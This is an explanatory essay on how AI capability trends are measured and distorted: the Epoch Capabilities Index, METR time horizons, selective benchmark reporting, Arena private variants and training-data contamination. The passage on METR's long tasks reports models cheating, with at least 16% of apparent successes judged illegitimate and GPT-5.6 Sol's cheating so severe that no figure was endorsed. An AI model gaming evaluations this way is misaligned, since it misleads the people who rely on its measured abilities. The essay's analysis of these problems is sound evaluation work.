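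Fable 5 may be an example of such a leap. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it as "the first public Mythos-class model", which implies that Anthropic already had a model of that class. Epoch AI's data contain no earlier Mythos-class model, so the whole gain appears on 9 June 2026, twelve days after Claude Opus 4.8 was released. Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Opus 4.8, which works out at an implausible 144 points a year.

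Withdrawn models make it unclear what counts as "available". On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). On 16 June, Artificial Analysis still listed Fable 5 first in one of its rankings, with a note that nobody could currently use it.

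A running maximum ignores such a withdrawal, so Epoch AI keeps the date of 9 June. An analyst who instead tracked the best model people could use each day would see the frontier fall from 162.5 to 161.7, the score of GPT-5.5 Pro, then rise again in July without any new model.

Anthropic's progress would look slower if the analyst used 1 July as the release date. The company gained 7.5 points from Claude Opus 4.6 in February to Fable 5, a rate of 22 points a year with the June date and 19 with the July date. The June date is better for measuring capability because Anthropic had clearly finished the model by then. A study of what customers could do with AI in June should count the 19 days without the model.

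## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

A capability trend has release dates on its horizontal axis and usually a scale that combines many tests on its vertical axis. If one point on that scale represents a larger improvement at some levels than at others, steady progress will look uneven.

### Saturation

On many benchmarks, scores follow a logistic curve, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. The table shows a developer whose models improve by the same amount every year.

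| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

The developer improves at a constant rate throughout, but the yearly gain rises from 7 points to 23 by year 3 and falls back to 7 by year 6. An analyst might conclude from these gains that progress had tripled in speed and then stalled.

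*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

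An analyst can partly undo the flattening by inverting the logistic curve. If 25% (the result of guessing) counts as zero and 93.5% as a perfect score, GPT-4o is 0.43 steps (rows of the table) above GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 is 0.40 steps above GPT-4o. These gains are almost equal, although the raw gains were 2.3 and 1.5 points. But the calculation magnifies small errors. If GPT-4.1 had answered one more question in a hundred correctly, its gain would have nearly doubled, to 0.77 steps.

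### How item response theory joins benchmarks

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where researchers needed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI uses it to build the ECI. The central formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

expected score = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The model's ability, θ, is the number published in the ECI. The benchmark's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the expected score is 50%. The benchmark's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the expected score rises with ability around that point.

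Two benchmarks in the ECI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different discriminations. WeirdML tests unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from a score of 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

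At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier crosses WeirdML's useful range in two and a half years and ARC-AGI's in about eleven months. A benchmark with high discrimination separates similar models well but saturates sooner.

Two benchmarks can be put on one scale using models that have taken both. Suppose both tests have a discrimination of 1. Model A scores 50% on an old test. Model B scores 88% on the old test and 27% on a new, harder one. Model C has taken only the new test and scores 73%. According to the first table, A is level with the old test's difficulty. B is two steps above the old test's difficulty and one step below the new test's, so the new test is three steps harder. C is one step above the new test's difficulty and therefore four steps above A, although A and C have no test in common.

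This whole comparison depends on model B. If its score on the new test should have been 12% instead of 27%, the new test is four steps harder than the old one, and C is five steps above A. Every other model that took only the new test also moves up by a step. An error in linking two tests can therefore look like a jump in capability level.

An error in the new test's discrimination is worse, because it changes the slope of measured progress. Two models that score 27% and 73% on the new test are two steps apart if its discrimination is 1, but only one step apart if it is 2. An analyst who uses 1 when the true value is 2 will double the measured rate of progress from the date models move to the new test.

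### Estimating the ECI and fixing its scale

A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations at once by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover just under a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and the formula predicts the rest. The paper used least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, and added a mild penalty on extreme values.

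Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity and estimates how noisy each benchmark is. The calculation doesn't use release dates or information about computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores, not from an assumption that later models are better.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged. So does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every benchmark's discrimination. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an early language test, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated ability was 1.81 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

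The ECI puts the same two models at 130 and 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. The paper's frontier trend of 0.55 units a year is therefore roughly 13 ECI points a year. Neither rate means anything by itself, but the ratio between two slopes is the same in both units.

### Where the joins are weak

The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large difference in ability hardly changes the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its estimates for these benchmarks are less certain and probably too high. The estimates improve only when stronger models reach the steep part of the curve.

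The newest models have the opposite problem, because they score near the top of most existing tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjusting for guessing. A model that scored above 90% on everything would get no ECI until someone built harder tests.

The ECI leaves out models from before 2023. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* calls this a mistake, because extending the series back over tests that have already saturated would show how well the method will cope when today's tests saturate. The short history also makes acceleration harder to detect, because it leaves less than two years of data for measuring the rate of progress before the first reasoning models.

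The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Adding more programming tests would therefore raise Claude's scores relative to other models' scores. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

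### Anthropic's version of the index

The AECI uses the same formula with different data. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners in April 2026. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic counts each configuration of a model, such as with and without reasoning, as a separate model.

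Only a few tests and models connect the internal scores to the public ones, so Anthropic warns that AECI and ECI scores are not comparable. Most of the benchmarks are also too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score particularly uncertain, even though that score matters most for any claim of recent acceleration.

Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the result depends on a few benchmarks, but it cannot reveal a bias that most of them share. If Anthropic's collection leans towards programming, nearly every random sample will too. Anthropic names benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they cannot check the AECI values without the private benchmarks.

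### The time horizon, step by step

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, avoids some of these joins by measuring difficulty in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization applies it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
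2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.
3. It runs each AI model six times on every task and reviews suspicious successes for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against human time and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

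Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in step 4 as:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β is the steepness of the curve. The log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

A model with a time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7 has a predicted success rate of 80% on half-hour tasks, 67% on one-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. Its "80% time horizon" is therefore 30 minutes. All of these times are how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

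This is item response theory, except that the logarithm of the time humans take replaces difficulty. METR does not need to infer a task's difficulty from the scores of AI models, and the result is in units that people understand. But the measure covers only tasks that people have timed or whose times experts can estimate.

### Why long time horizons are uncertain

METR needs tasks both easier and harder than a model's 50% point to locate it, but the suite has few that are hard enough for recent models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which compiles METR's published data, counts 228 tasks in the suite, including 31 of eight hours or more and only five of 16 hours or more.

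METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at the recent rate of one doubling every 129 days. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

A single task can change such a result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20 hours. METR later corrected a statistical setting, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours.

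The time horizon also depends on which successes count. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the problem was severe enough that METR declined to endorse any figure. Its estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest and lowest figures are over four and a half doublings apart, or about 19 months of progress at the recent rate.

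Human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend under different assumptions about these times. An error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This fits the general rule that a constant distortion changes a trend's level but not its slope.

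One possible distortion would grow with task difficulty. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

### From Time Horizon 1 to the latest version

The original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026 METR replaced its first task suite, Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, roughly 20% shorter than the estimate from the old suite.

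This revision raised measured growth from about fivefold to about sevenfold a year, although the models had not changed. An analyst who took the older part of a trend from one version and the newer part from the other could therefore find an acceleration caused only by the change of suite. After the correction of March 2026, the doubling time was 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 days.

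METR published its latest version on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) looks at public models' abilities in work related to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which is within the interval of the previous estimate, so the new figure is compatible with an unchanged rate even before allowing for the change of tasks.

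The new version also adds open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

### The argument that no scale has equal units

All of these scales rank models, but a claim of acceleration also requires comparing the sizes of gains at different points on a scale. Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that no existing measure of AI capability supports such comparisons. Nobody has shown that one ECI point or one doubling of the time horizon is the same amount of capability anywhere on its scale, the way one degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of warming.

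The size of a gain in time horizon looks different depending on whether an analyst plots it in minutes or in doublings. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, this one update added more than all earlier AI progress combined. Measured in doublings, the update added 1.3, compared with 13 between GPT-2, which had a time horizon of two seconds, and Opus 4.5.

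Lewis thinks the logarithmic version is closer to what people mean by capability, because human completion times grow exponentially with difficulty. A child may take far longer than an adult to multiply two numbers, but few people would call the adult a thousand times better at mathematics. On this view, the exponential curve reflects how human completion times grow with difficulty as much as it reflects progress in AI.

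Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human, and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between two and 32 minutes, where each doubling adds a quarter of a unit. Suppose also that a line of models gains one unit of ability every year.

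| Year | Ability | Time horizon | Doublings that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | – |
| 1 | 1 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 32 minutes | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 64 minutes | 1 |

Steady improvement produces a burst in year 2 and then an apparent return to normal.

The real data do not follow this pattern. In Lee's time horizons, the frontier rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months while it crossed most of the flat stretch. Over the next 14 months, up to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half months. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon were at the bottom of its interval, about five hours, the doubling time would be under five months. Correcting for the flat stretch would lower the earlier growth rate and make the later speed-up larger.

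Lewis's main objection concerns discrimination, which is on average about 1.5 times as high in the ECI's benchmarks from 2024 or later as in the older ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time and are especially good at these tasks. The mix of tests may have shifted towards the new models' strengths, so that the scale began to measure something slightly different.

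The time horizon also combines different sets of tasks. Its easiest quarter consists mostly of very short software actions, and most of the rest comes from a separate set of longer tasks called HCAST. Lewis expects the longer tasks to have higher discrimination, because each combines many small steps and a slightly better success rate per step makes a large difference over the whole task. Progress at a constant rate would then look faster once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The same distortion could explain the speed-up that analysts found in 2024 on both scales, in which case the two results would not be independent evidence of acceleration.

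Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", since real acceleration on a sound scale could produce the same pattern. WeirdML, a single test with no joins and low discrimination, showed no acceleration, as expected if the argument is right. But such a test is also poor at detecting real changes.

### Replies to the argument

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the ECI is linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It says the absolute slope is meaningless, but that a change in slope on the fixed scale indicates faster or slower progress. The arbitrary units don't affect this comparison, because stretching the whole scale evenly leaves the ratio of two slopes unchanged. However, the scale could still be stretched only in its upper part, which would make steady progress look like acceleration.

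Reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year and non-reasoning models 6, a ratio of 2.3. If a stretched scale explained the whole difference, each point gained at the faster rate would represent only 43% as much capability as a point gained at the slower one. If the ECI had completely ignored the 1.5-fold rise in discrimination, correcting the mistake would reduce the ratio to about 1.6. But the ECI estimates a separate discrimination for each benchmark, so it should already account for much of this effect. A shift in the subjects that the tests cover is harder to rule out, because the formula includes only one kind of ability.

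Agreement between scales offers some further support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line between its ability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it gave a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's estimate. The earlier rate of 6 points a year corresponds to a doubling every ten months, slower than the seven months in METR's original paper.

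This agreement makes it unlikely that either trend is a quirk of one organization's data. Both could still share a distortion, and Lewis proposes one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond the original software tasks and found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the time horizons themselves differed. This is stronger evidence for exponential growth in general than for a change of rate in 2024.

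Analysts can also express the gap between two models in months of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this by dividing the difference in their scores by the yearly trend. The ten best models in the paper scored within about 0.2 units of one another, which is a little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

An analyst can measure how many months a model is behind the frontier without using a trend. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6 on the ECI in May 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to pass that score, at the end of March 2025, so GPT-5.5 Instant was about 13 months behind. This calculation uses only the order of the scores, so stretching the scale can't change the result.

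No earlier model matches a record-setting model's score, so the analyst must extend the trend to say how far ahead it is. A line that starts at GPT-5's score of 150 and rises 14 points a year reaches 161.7 on 9 June 2026, the release date of Claude Fable 5. That model scored 162.5, which puts it about three weeks ahead of the trend. This figure again assumes that points above 160 are worth as much as the points below, but the assumption applies only to the last stretch of the scale. Claims of acceleration rest on record-setting models, so expressing their lead in months reduces the problem of unequal units but does not remove it.

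## Selective reporting and training for the test

An index carries over any bias in the scores it combines. For the ECI, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, takes many results from outside leaderboards and uses developers' own figures for other benchmarks. A launch announcement is more exposed to bias because the developer chooses the tests, the settings and the rival models for comparison.

### How an announcement can overstate a gain

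A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores by choosing which ones to report. Suppose it runs 20 benchmarks on a new model, and the gains over its predecessor average 3 points with a standard deviation of 2. If the announcement shows only the ten largest gains, their average is about 4.5 points. If every launch is reported this way, an analyst who adds up the announced gains would overstate progress by 3 points after two launches and by 6 after four, so more frequent releases would look like faster progress. Comparing the first and last models on one fixed set of benchmarks avoids this error.

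When a developer drops a benchmark from its announcements, outsiders often can't tell whether the new model did badly or the test stopped being informative. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified because of concerns that models had seen the answers in training.

Extra attempts also raise scores. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, scored 77.9% on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and 86.7% when the testers took the most common of many answers to each problem. If a developer used this method for its new model but not for the older one, the reported gain would be almost nine points larger.

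Tools have a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points when neither model had tools, and by 11.6 when both could search the web and run code. Comparing Mythos Preview with tools to Opus 4.6 without them would have shown a gain of 24.7 points.

The choice of test setup can also change a model's lead over a rival. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Anthropic's main table shows Mythos Preview 6.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had used a specialized harness for GPT-5.4's score. When Anthropic ran GPT-5.4 itself, the model scored lower and Mythos Preview's lead was 13.7 points. With corrected tasks and a four-hour time limit for both models, the lead was 16.8 points.

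Many developers don't re-run their rivals' models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight re-ran the competing models under one setup, and 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere. Choosing an outdated rival further inflates a new model's apparent lead. At the frontier's pace of 14 ECI points a year, a rival six months behind adds about 7 points.

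### The best of many private variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some providers had tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

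The researchers estimated the advantage in two ways. In a simulation, they gave all variants an average score of 1200 and recorded the best result as the number of variants grew. The paper reports the outcome inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 in its description of the simulation.

They also ran two experiments on the real site. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them. In the second, they submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The uncertainty intervals overlapped in both pairs.

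LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect and objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread of scores in their simulation. LMArena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and said the gain fades as new votes arrive. It also said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every provider.

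The two estimates differ mainly because they assume different spreads in the scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. The best of 50 is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so LMArena's 11 points imply a standard deviation of about 5. The real experiment falls in between, at about 11, if Aya-Vision-8B's interval of roughly 21 points either way is a 95% interval. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so the observed difference of 17 is unremarkable.

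LMArena is right that luck affects a score less as new votes come in, but new votes don't erase a real difference between variants. A provider that tests 27 variants can find the one whose style voters like best, and that variant will keep its advantage. LMArena considers this useful because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. For someone measuring capability, the value of such a gain depends on whether the model has also improved at anything besides pleasing voters.

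An experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, but the version Meta released to the public lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under the later policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, providers may still test variants privately, but Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. To get a score at launch for an unreleased model, a provider must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

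### Contamination and practice

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how the coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench. The test environment contained each software project's full history, including later changes, and the model read the solutions there.

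Training for the tested skills is harder to classify. A developer that wants a higher score on a bug-fixing test can build thousands of new bug-fixing exercises without copying any test questions. The model may become better at fixing bugs in general, but if it mostly learns the format of the test, the higher score overstates the improvement. Most training of this kind probably does some of both, and a search for copied questions cannot separate the two effects.

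A better check is whether the gain carries over to other tests. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts that resemble Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the real site. Still, the experiment shows that training on data similar to a test can double a model's result on that test without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

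### What Anthropic could show for Mythos Preview

Only a developer can search its own training data. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes checks on several benchmarks, each with a different outcome.

Anthropic checked for memorized answers on three versions of SWE-bench. A Claude model compared each answer with the official solution and estimated the probability that it was memorized, and a second program looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any attempt by any tested model looked suspicious, and compared the models' scores on the remaining problems at every level of strictness. At its reference setting, which removed 8% to 15% of the problems, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Its smallest lead on the three versions had been 9.5 points, so at least 6 points remained.

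CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, was more heavily contaminated. Anthropic found most of its questions and answers in the training data. It rewrote 100 items to change their correct answers, for example by asking about the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the rewritten items, which suggests memorization had not helped them much. With only 100 items, chance can move a score by 3 or 4 points, so the check could have missed a small effect.

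Anthropic left out a third benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it had found many of the test's images in the training data and could not easily rewrite the questions. Without that explanation, readers could not tell whether Anthropic was hiding a bad score.

Anthropic had Mythos Preview answer questions from the web research test BrowseComp without searching or reasoning first, and it still got 24.0% right. Some of those answers involved long deductions, so Anthropic considers 15.1%, the share of correct answers among short responses, a better upper limit on memorization. On the normal test, Mythos Preview had beaten Opus 4.6 by only 3.2 points. Memorization could explain that whole gain if Opus 4.6 had memorized fewer answers, but a reader would need the same check on that model to find out.

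The SWE-bench result is strong evidence that memorization is not the main cause of the gain there. But the checks rely on Anthropic's own models and on data that no outsider can inspect, and they do not measure training for the tested skills. Anthropic's best evidence on that point is that Mythos Preview also improved on private coding benchmarks.

### Whether the advantage has grown

Like any other distortion, a reporting advantage changes the slope only while it grows. Suppose models actually improve by 14 points a year, and selective reporting adds 1 point to scores at the start of the year and 4 at the end. Published scores then rise by 17 points, a slope ratio of 1.2. To double the published rate, the advantage would have to grow by 14 points every year.

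Comparing reported scores with independent tests gives some idea of the size of the advantage. For the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Epoch AI measured 55%. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings. It later compared its own scores with reported ones for eight models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found no significant difference for any of them. The reported scores were on average only 0.7 points higher, or 1.1 points higher without the one score that came from an outside tester rather than the developer. The comparison was too weak to detect a gap of a few points for a single model, but a typical gap of ten points would have been obvious.

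Larger gaps between developers' scores and independent ones still occur. In April 2025, Epoch AI measured OpenAI's o3 at about 10% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that OpenAI's higher figure probably came from a version with more computing power than the public model.

In 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched leading American models released about two months earlier. CAISI used some non-public benchmarks and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old by CAISI's count. The six months between these estimates correspond to about 7 ECI points. The two sets of tests were different, so some of that gap may come from the choice of subjects.

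Wu and colleagues' results come closest to showing a trend. They first test whether a model has seen a software project by asking it to complete distinctive lines of the project's code. They then check whether the official fix was in the project before the model's training data ended. If so, they count the problem as contaminated. The table compares the success rate of each model's best submission on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems with its rate on the problems not counted as contaminated.

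| Model | Release | All problems | Problems judged clean | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 11.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | September 2024 | 64.6% | 55.0% | 9.6 |
| Doubao-Seed | 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the gap between scores on all problems and scores on uncontaminated ones grew, which made progress look faster than it was. The gap then shrank. From o1 to Doubao-Seed, the score rose by 14.2 points on all problems and by 19.7 on the uncontaminated ones, so contamination made progress look slower than it was in that period.

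Part of each difference arises because the clean set contains more hard problems. Adjusting for this with the paper's own difficulty ratings reduces the difference to about 7 points for GPT-4 and 1 point for Doubao-Seed, so it still falls from GPT-4 to Doubao-Seed. The submissions also used different agent software, and the data end in October 2025.

None of these sources compares the same developers on the same tests year after year, so a growing advantage remains possible. But the contamination study found a decline, and the gaps on GPQA Diamond were small in 2025. The large gap for DeepSeek V4 involves only one developer, which was not setting the frontier.

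### Remedies and their limits

When independent testers fix the settings, the developer no longer chooses the number of attempts, the tools or the rival models used for comparison. The settings still affect scores a great deal. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness, the software that runs the model on the test, moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A standard harness makes models easier to compare, but it can understate what a model achieves with software designed for it. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors run both setups and publish both results at launch.

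Independent testers also make mistakes, and these may affect the newest models most. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosting companies. Some companies returned errors, cut answers short or ignored the effort setting, and they handled the recent model GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. An early independent score may therefore be too low, which would make recent progress look slower than it was.

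Private or newly written questions make contamination less likely. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on the USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2026, which took place after the model's training data ended. But *Position* (2026), a workshop paper on evaluation scores, estimates that a fixed public test lasts six to twelve months before training data overlaps with it too much. Private questions can also leak, because testers who use a model through the developer's servers send the questions to the developer. Testers must also link each new set of questions to the old one, which risks the errors described in the previous section.

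If every developer reported the same fixed list of benchmarks for every model, developers couldn't choose only the favourable ones. But they would know exactly what to train for, and the tests would gradually become saturated. Replacing a few tests at a time, and running the old and new ones on the same models, would reduce both problems.

### Best and consistent performance

Repeated trials reduce the role of luck. They also let evaluators choose whether to report how often a model succeeds or how often it succeeds every time, a choice that a single score hides. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both for 18 models. Their benchmark has 544 simple prompts in 136 groups of four, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They collected six answers to every prompt and used them to estimate how often a single answer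 was right, and how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four prompts in a group four times.

The five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time, but got all 16 right for only 86% of groups on average. Newer versions improved much more on the stricter measure:

| Earlier and later model | Single answer | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 85.7% to 93.4% (+7.7) | 49.7% to 73.7% (+24.0) |
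| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | 96.8% to 97.8% (+1.0) | 83.4% to 92.4% (+9.0) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash | 83.8% to 87.1% (+3.3) | 44.7% to 56.8% (+12.1) |

A developer could truthfully announce either column. The gains in the right column are larger mainly because small error rates add up over 16 answers. If errors were independent, a model that is right 90% of the time would get all 16 right in 19% of cases. This rises to 44% for a model that is right 95% of the time, and to 100% for one that is always right. Two equal gains of 5 points become gains of 25 and 56 points, so steady progress looks like acceleration. The effect is weaker in the real data because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same prompts.

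The effort setting can change which of two models scores higher. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 points on the stricter measure. At low effort, it scored 74.3%, while the older model scored 80.9%. The intervals are wide, so neither difference is certain, but either model could look better in an announcement that showed only one setting.

The Google researchers who built the test kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at everyday tasks. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly. To limit contamination, the researchers published 112 of the prompts and kept the other 432 private.

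Repeating a test does not correct a biased choice of questions, and a model that has memorized an answer will give it every time. Repetition also does not show how much a score depends on luck in training, which can only be measured by training the model more than once. Only four of the 40 reports that Türkoğlu examined mentioned more than one training run.

### Incentives in both directions

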